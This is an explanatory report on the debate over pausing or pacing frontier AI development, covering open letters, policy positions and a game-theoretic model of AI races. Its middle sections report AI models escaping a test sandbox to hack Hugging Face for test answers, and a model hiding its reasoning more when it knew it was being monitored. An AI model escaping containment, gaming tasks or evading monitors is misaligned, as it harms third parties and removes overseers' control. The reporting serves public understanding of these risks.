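# Pausing AI development or finding another approach: is a pause impossible and unwise?

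## What do people mean by pausing AI, and what are the alternatives?

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt to making AI systems more capable, for a set time or until stated conditions hold. It stops work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and their successors, while people keep using existing AI. A small group of companies leads frontier development, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

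An open letter brought the idea of pausing AI to wide public attention in March 2023. Some of the best-known opponents of a pause now agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they argue that pausing is impossible and unwise, and that another approach should take its place. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which kind of pause they mean.

### The terms

A modern AI model's behaviour emerges from hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, which developers set through an automated training process rather than writing the behaviour line by line. Training compute is the number of operations this process uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 operations. A model's capability also depends on its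 algorithms. On the historical trend that the paper cites, better algorithms reduce the operations needed to reach the same capability each year to about a third of the previous year's number.

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It is hard partly because nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal. Developers instead train models to behave well and then test whether they do.

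Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, though definitions vary. Scher and colleagues require it to beat humans at all cognitive tasks, while Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, an announcement for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, writes of "most" such tasks. A ban on AI that beats humans at most tasks would apply much earlier than a ban on AI that beats them at all tasks.

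Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI does research that makes the next more capable. It comes in degrees. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer. In a second essay two months later, he described "full" recursive self-improvement as models building their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do that yet but may be able to soon.

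Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cites a December 2025 warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that such a loss could be catastrophic and irreversible.

### Why some researchers expect extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work, has made the argument longest and most bluntly. Its researchers set it out in *The Problem* (2024).

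MIRI's researchers begin by arguing that AI will not stall at the human level. Once computers could do a task at all, they have tended to overtake people quickly. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. The researchers then argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that with today's methods those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. Training rewards outward behaviour, and nobody can yet examine a model and tell what it would do in circumstances unlike its training. Finally, they argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It might kill people on purpose, to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something that does not require human survival.

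Much of the dispute is about the wrong-goals step. MIRI's researchers think extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present understanding. Amodei thinks that careful training, better tools for inspecting models and a willingness to hold a model back can make the risk very small. Other informed people hold views in between. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything.

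These numbers are judgments, and nobody has a method for measuring the probability. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has at different times suggested 10% within twenty years and more than 50%. A person can take a pause seriously without sharing MIRI's near-certainty. Scher and colleagues base their own case for a halt on the claim that even 10% is unacceptable.

### One word, several proposals

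In 2023, a group of people who all thought AI was dangerous held an online debate about pausing it, but disagreed on what a pause meant. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sorted the positions into five. Some people wanted a simple pause of a fixed length. Others wanted a "surgical" pause, starting just before AI becomes dangerous and lasting about as long as the leading developers' head start. A third group wanted a regulatory pause, lasting until governments had an agency able to vet new models. The last two groups wanted a total stop and no pause at all, respectively.

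The proposals differ on who stops, what they stop doing, for how long, what triggers the pause and what ends it. Small changes in any of these produce very different policies. The surgical pause, for instance, needs no treaty, because one leading company could in principle carry it out alone. But somebody has to recognise when AI is about to become dangerous, and Alexander thought that people might not.

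The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a simple pause, in which all laboratories would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly, and it said explicitly that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

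Scher and colleagues go much further. Their draft treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a limit DeepSeek-R1 would exceed, and inspectors would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute limit ineffective. It has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades.

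In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence alone. Several sources called this a "pause", including Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first. The blogger thezvi argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that some of the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence for years, so on their own forecast the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

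Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow, without stopping them. Amodei's version would rely on outside evaluators working inside the companies, legal powers to block dangerous models, and a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios, describes a slower version in *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), a group of state lawmakers called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves and to keep working together until safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

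The mildest proposal is to develop the tools for slowing AI later, without slowing it yet. In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to do this. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 of them had signed by the next day, including Amodei. Fortune (2026) reported their premise that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately.

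| Proposal | Who acts | What stops | How long | What sets it off | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, from the Future of Life Institute | All laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Immediate | The end of the period; no test to pass |
| Indefinite halt, from Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the US and China, aiming at every country | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | As long as necessary, perhaps decades | An international agreement, possibly in stages | Still open; perhaps a years-long record of success in alignment and expert consensus on the methods |
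| Prohibition on superintelligence, from the 2025 statement | Unspecified; in effect, every developer | Building superintelligence only | No fixed term | Unspecified | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Pacing, from Amodei | Frontier companies under law, other countries later by agreement | Nothing outright; stronger models wait before helping to build the next ones | 60 to 90 days per model at first | Each significantly more capable model | The wait runs out, unless an agency extends it |
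| Tools built now for later use, from the July 2026 letter | The US government, with other countries | Nothing yet | Not applicable | A later decision to slow down | Left to that decision |

The categories overlap. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* quotes Russell comparing mere slowing to approaching a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants a barrier that developers may pass only after showing that a system is safe, as with aircraft and medicines, and he reads Amodei's proposal as including one. If regulators set the barrier so high that nobody could pass it, pacing would become a pause in practice.

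A pause can also be a first step toward negotiations. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project advises the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leadership is set on racing, the United States would resume but go as slowly as it could without losing.

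### "Impossible" and "unwise"

"Impossible and unwise" is shorthand for a position that people word in different ways. Amodei (2026) came close to it in November, when he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely.

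The position joins two claims. To call a pause impossible is to say that the relevant parties could not agree on it, could not check that the others were complying, or could not keep it going. To call it unwise is to say that it would do more harm than good even if it worked as designed. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues the "impossible" half from nuclear history: five recognised states had the bomb when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into being, and four more have acquired it since. That record bears on whether states keep such treaties. It says nothing about whether a pause on AI would be good if they did. (It is also ambiguous as a record. In the 2023 debate David Manheim argued that without international cooperation more countries would have nuclear weapons.)

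A person can think a pause is impossible without thinking it unwise, or the reverse. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt, who reports the remark, sees no sign that the companies can or will do it. Someone who shares both views thinks a pause would be wise but doubts that it will happen voluntarily. By contrast, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, worries that a pause would succeed too well. Investment would collapse, AI would enter a long winter, and humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

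Whether a pause is possible or wise also depends on when it happens. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that it will get harder to enforce as chips spread and algorithms improve. So governments might become willing to pause just as compliance becomes impractical to verify. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weaker models of that time. He thinks they can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He uses this to argue for pacing, but it also removes one of the older objections to a pause.

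The claim that a pause is both impossible and unwise sometimes refers to two different pauses. The United States could stop alone, but that might well be unwise, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A worldwide pause would avoid that problem but is much harder to get. Someone who calls the worldwide pause impossible and the American one unwise has not yet shown that any single pause is both. Amodei's argument goes further. His worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that they would not join, but the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely would count against even a global pause that everyone observed. His disagreement with MIRI about such a pause is then mostly about whether people can build AI safely, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't.

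Even if every proposed pause is both impossible and unwise, it doesn't follow that pacing, company safeguards or anything else would prevent a catastrophe. Some alternatives face the same obstacles that are supposed to make a pause impossible. Amodei's own plan ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and he acknowledges how hard it would be to verify compliance. Lifland thinks Amodei puts too little emphasis on that coordination, because getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi goes further and argues that most AI companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, and that every other option is at least as doomed except not building them. This is an argument against the alternatives to a pause, but it leaves open whether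 anyone could get the world not to build such systems.

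## How did the argument reach its present form?

For three years, most of the people who wanted AI companies to pause were outsiders. In the summer of 2026, employees and executives at those companies began asking for restraint after AI systems they were testing broke into other firms' computers. Most of them asked for something weaker than a pause.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. It proposed a six-month pause, during which companies would work with outside experts to write shared safety protocols that would make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

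Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its reforms would take longer than six months, but it hoped a pause would help build the political will for them. It also rejected the objection that other countries would catch up, arguing that six months was too short. That argument works only if the pause is short and the lead is long. Scher and colleagues later estimated that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind, and the argument cannot be used to defend a halt lasting decades.

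The Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists there, who had voluntarily halted experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on rules for doing them safely. But no AI company voluntarily stopped development.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve the problem. Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, thought the letter drew attention to science-fiction scenarios and away from harm that AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite halt, because solving alignment might take decades.

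Six months after the letter, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, noted that companies and consumers had instead adopted AI faster. After a year, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote for the Institute that the AI companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments had done more. President Biden had ordered developers to share their safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley in England, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre still thought the most powerful systems were largely ungoverned, and concluded that someone outside the companies would have to impose safety on them.

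The episode is decent evidence that competing companies won't stop just because outsiders ask them to. It is much weaker evidence about a government-enforced pause, since no government took up the letter's fallback request for a moratorium.

### The 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Institute made another appeal, in a single sentence that Hardin reproduces. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

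The statement has no time limit, unlike the 2023 letter, so anyone who wants to build superintelligence would first have to convince scientists and the public. It also covers only superintelligence, which does not exist yet, while the letter would have stopped the next generation of models, which companies were about to build and sell. That difference probably made the statement easier to sign.

Hardin's list of signatories includes Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as well as Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and five Nobel laureates also signed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a short statement on extinction risk in 2023, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatures was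 about 50,000 then and has since passed 134,000.

The signatories disagree about what the sentence means. One of them wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, a description that Russell rejects.

The Institute released a national poll with the statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because a person can dislike the status quo without having any view about a race. The 64% is better evidence of what the public thinks about the proposal, though the organisation that released the poll was campaigning for it.

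### The Hugging Face incident

Anthropic had begun to change its position before the summer. In February 2026 it gave up a unilateral commitment in its safety policy, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed at the same time that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog.

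In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. The models escaped it, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to take them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and attributed it to a combination of models, including its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

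A month later OpenAI published a technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted staff to suspicious activity, and the people on call decided to let the test continue. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. During the attack itself the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged this by sometimes rewarding models for completing tasks in unintended ways.

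Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Even Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

These incidents can be read as bad engineering. OpenAI had deliberately removed protections, and it described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Anthropic's models attacked real targets after a contractor told them they were in a simulation and left them connected to the internet. According to the Hindustan Times, Amodei all but admits that the summer's incidents were avoidable. But in the newspaper's account, OpenAI's model knew that it was attacking a real company. That is closer to what MIRI's researchers fear, a system that pursues a goal by means its makers never intended. The OpenAI incident doesn't show that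 a superintelligence would kill anyone, but it makes it hard to argue that AI systems escape their developers' control only in theory.

Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that before the attack he would have opposed making companies slow down, but that afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt until it had fixed serious alignment problems.

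### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request was for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

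The letter leaves open whether or when anyone should slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want to be able to slow down if they have to, under rules that bind every company at once and that a neutral party can check.

The letter's senior signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Several Anthropic co-founders signed alongside Amodei, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that the signatories made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He thought xAI, Musk's AI company,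 was conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

The letter's wording was broad enough for signatories who disagreed widely, as their comments show. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who goes by viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of MIRI thought that the letter understated the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, he argued, somebody would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes. thezvi agreed that the opening was too soft but defended the vagueness, because more explicit wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

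That trade probably worked politically. A week later Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, publicly supported the letter. In his office's *STATEMENT* (2026), he cited the escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and called for mandatory rules, which the letter had not requested.

### September 2026

By early September Pachocki (2026), one of the letter's most senior signatories, wanted more than tools. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

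His main reason was technical. OpenAI checks its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company has tried not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that a model has no incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write. The Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, could fill its written reasoning with irrelevant phrases and still answer a question correctly. In some tests it hid the most when testers made it aware of the monitoring.

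Pachocki wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He called for restraint and was worried about recursive self-improvement, but he wrote that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, still directs its research towards it because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that, two days after his essay, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

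On the same day, 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people there really do believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

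Coxon's charge was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The Next Web points out that he did not call the safety work fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that people under pressure to race end up cutting corners. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so it is hard to dismiss his post as marketing for the company, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

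The post had over 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that it left out the most essential question, what anyone should do.

The July letter was a request for the means to slow down in the future. On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies must slow the growth of capabilities, starting by bringing outside evaluators into their laboratories. Altman and Musk supported him the same day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*).

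Altman and Musk offered less support than they appeared to. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, but he committed OpenAI only to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Withholding a finished model from the public would not address the risk that most worried Amodei and Pachocki, which arises when a company uses a model internally to build the next one.

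Critics suspected the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and that their pleas for government help were requests for protection from competitors. Amodei answers that companies need at least a waiver from competition law, because a court could treat a joint slowdown as collusion. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wants stricter rules, accused the industry of warning about AI in public while its lobbyists worked against regulation. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

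### The American government's answer

The July letter had asked for help from the Trump administration, whose officials had argued that international governance of AI would hold the United States back in competition with China, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

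Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel", and said only China would win from a slowdown. He has since softened his tone more than his policy. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

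The same administration has restricted individual models. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not limit what the companies could train next, so they were not the kind of pause the 2023 letter meant. But they show that the government can make frontier companies suspend or delay access to a model at short notice.

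Relations with China make an agreement harder. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models. A viral post, purportedly by an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared Anthropic building superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

### Who stands where in December 2026

| Position | Who holds it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | MIRI, including Soares, Yudkowsky and Scher and colleagues; the campaign group PauseAI | No more powerful general AI until people know how to build it safely, which MIRI thinks may take decades |
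| Ban superintelligence only | The Future of Life Institute, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the other signatories of the 2025 statement | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; other AI work continues |
| Pace | Amodei, Altman, Pachocki and Hassabis; Musk, with his reservation about research | Slower growth in capabilities, with outside checks and eventually international agreement |
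| Continue with safeguards | The Trump administration | Keep ahead of China, accept some guardrails, and restrict particular models when officials see a danger |

Some people belong in more than one row. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, who want an American pause as a step towards a slowdown, think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Coxon is hard to place in any row because he has condemned the race without proposing a way out of it.

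Hassabis would support a pause if everyone else joined it, so his place in the table depends on what others do. Anthropic's position is less clear. The company's June request for a globally coordinated way to pause is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in November that pausing is infeasible and undesirable. The two can be consistent if the mechanism is a precaution that Amodei hopes never to use in full. But anyone who thinks a worldwide pause is infeasible has to explain why governments could still run a mechanism for one.

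## If one company or country stopped, would the others race ahead?

People who call a pause infeasible usually mean that others would not join it. The racing argument is that whoever stopped would fall behind, and somebody less careful would build superintelligence anyway. Bessent put it briefly when he said that the Chinese won't pause.

### The argument step by step

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is simple, because it more or less emerges from enough data and computation. If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology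 has so much economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal.

The step about companies is hard to dispute, since several of them have similarly advanced models. The step about governments is a forecast of how China's leaders would answer a serious offer, and Amodei supports it only by pointing to how much the winner would gain and the lack of enforcement. The forecast could be wrong if someone found a way to check compliance, or if China's leaders came to fear the technology as much as he does.

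The same essay allows for a "slight moderation" in speed. Democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which might hold the autocracies back for a few years, and then use that lead to build AI more carefully. The argument implies that a leader can slow down by about as much as it is ahead. Amodei's later call for pacing rests on the same reasoning.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on an online forum, goes further and argues that no rational country would pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Rivals often cooperate because they expect to keep dealing with each other, and a country that cheats on a treaty today loses the other side's cooperation tomorrow. Game theorists have proved, in a result called the Folk Theorem, that this threat can be enough to keep both sides honest if they are likely enough to go on dealing with each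 other. But a race to superintelligence may have a last round, because once one side's AI improves faster than anyone else can follow, that side no longer needs cooperation and nobody can punish it. The essay also argues that secret work towards superintelligence could look exactly like ordinary research, so nobody could check compliance.

Nobody knows the odds that a rival is cheating, so the essay uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing without probabilities. For each option, you work out the most you could lose compared with having chosen best, then pick the option where that loss is smallest. A country that pauses while its rival secretly wins ends up permanently subordinate. A country that cheats and gets caught suffers sanctions or military strikes, which the essay treats as a limited loss. By this rule, each country should cheat, and uncertainty, usually a reason for caution, becomes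 a reason to race.

A reader replied that the AI might be the only winner. A country that cheats and builds a superintelligence it cannot control loses along with everyone else, so it gains nothing by cheating. This seriously weakens the argument, because minimax regret considers only worst cases, and if the worst case of cheating is extinction, the rule can just as easily recommend a pause. The essayist conceded that the argument assumes winning has a positive value, but answered that a pause would still encourage the most reckless actors to cheat, because the cautious ones would be keeping their word. That is a real problem for anyone designing a pause, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that pausing is irrational for everyone.

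### Two kinds of dilemma

Axios called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both stop. Promises don't solve this, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so only outside penalties can help.

In a trust dilemma, each side would rather stop if the other also stops, and races only because it fears that the other is racing. An agreement can then hold without heavy penalties if each side can see that the other is complying. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2025 that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it raises the risk of both a great-power war and a loss of control.

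The racing argument is right if a government that knew for certain its rival had stopped would keep going in order to win. In that case, an agreement alone will fail. If the government would instead be relieved and stop too, the main obstacle to a pause is suspicion that the rival won't stop.

### A model of the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a mathematical model to find out when a government would do which. (Two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.) Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four variables describe their situation:

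- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is near zero, the stronger effort always wins.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states, whoever causes it. Its unit is the value of winning safely, so C = 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good.

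A state that races while its rival pauses improves its odds of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win later, and if it does, there is no risk of catastrophe.

In a simplified case, the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state racing alone is certain to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so its expected value is 0.5. A state that breaks the pause will win but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. Breaking the pause is therefore better for that state only if C is below about 2.3.

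The appendix of the paper gives a general formula for the same threshold. In slightly rearranged notation, a state keeps a mutual pause when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

where L is that state's chance of losing when both sides behave alike. With W = 1, L = 0.5 and σ close to zero, this gives 1/0.15 × 0.5 − 1, or 2.33, as in the simplified case.

So a government that considers human extinction much worse than losing to its rival would keep the pause, even in a neck-and-neck race, if it trusted the other side to do the same. But if the rival is already racing, then in the simplified case a state does better by racing too, however large C is. If it pauses, it is certain to lose and still faces a 15% risk from its rival's AI, so it expects −0.15C. If it races, the risk is the same, but it has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0.425 − 0.15C. The racing argument is therefore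 correct that fear of extinction is no reason to stop alone, though it can be a good reason to keep an agreement.

The certainty in that example is extreme. The table applies the paper's formulas to less extreme cases, with W = 1 in every row and σ = 0.1 in all but the first.

| Situation | Keeps a pause if the rival does, once C exceeds | Pauses even if the rival races, once C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
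| Equal rivals; racing alone always wins | 2.3 | Never |
| Equal rivals; racing alone wins 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, with an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Laggard, with a 12% chance of winning if both behave alike | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The equal rivals in the second row are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, and both race even though they know it is dangerous. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where both would keep a mutual pause but neither will pause alone. When C is above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

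The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6 in the last two rows, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the trailing state races because this is its best chance to overtake. Amodei fears something close to this from China. This makes the trailing state harder to persuade, so American opinion about extinction matters less to a pause than the opinion of China's leaders.

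These results are sensitive to the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues infer it from surveys of AI researchers like the one Scher and colleagues cite, and from an older survey that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, but getting from those surveys to 15% takes judgment. They also note that median forecasts for extinction alone are often around 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk, the threshold in the simplified case would rise from 2.3 to 9, and at 1% it would be 49. A government that thinks racing is nearly safe will therefore be tempted to cheat unless it regards extinction as enormously worse than defeat. So whether states would keep a pause depends heavily on how dangerous they think AI is, and MIRI and Amodei disagree about how dangerous it is.

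Roussel and colleagues list other limits of their model. Its states move only once, while real ones would keep watching and reacting to each other. It has only two states, and adding more would probably make a pause harder. Neither state can race more carefully, although most of the companies say they want to do that. Each government acts as a single decision-maker, with no elections or lobbies. The race also ends as soon as one side succeeds, but in reality the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence.

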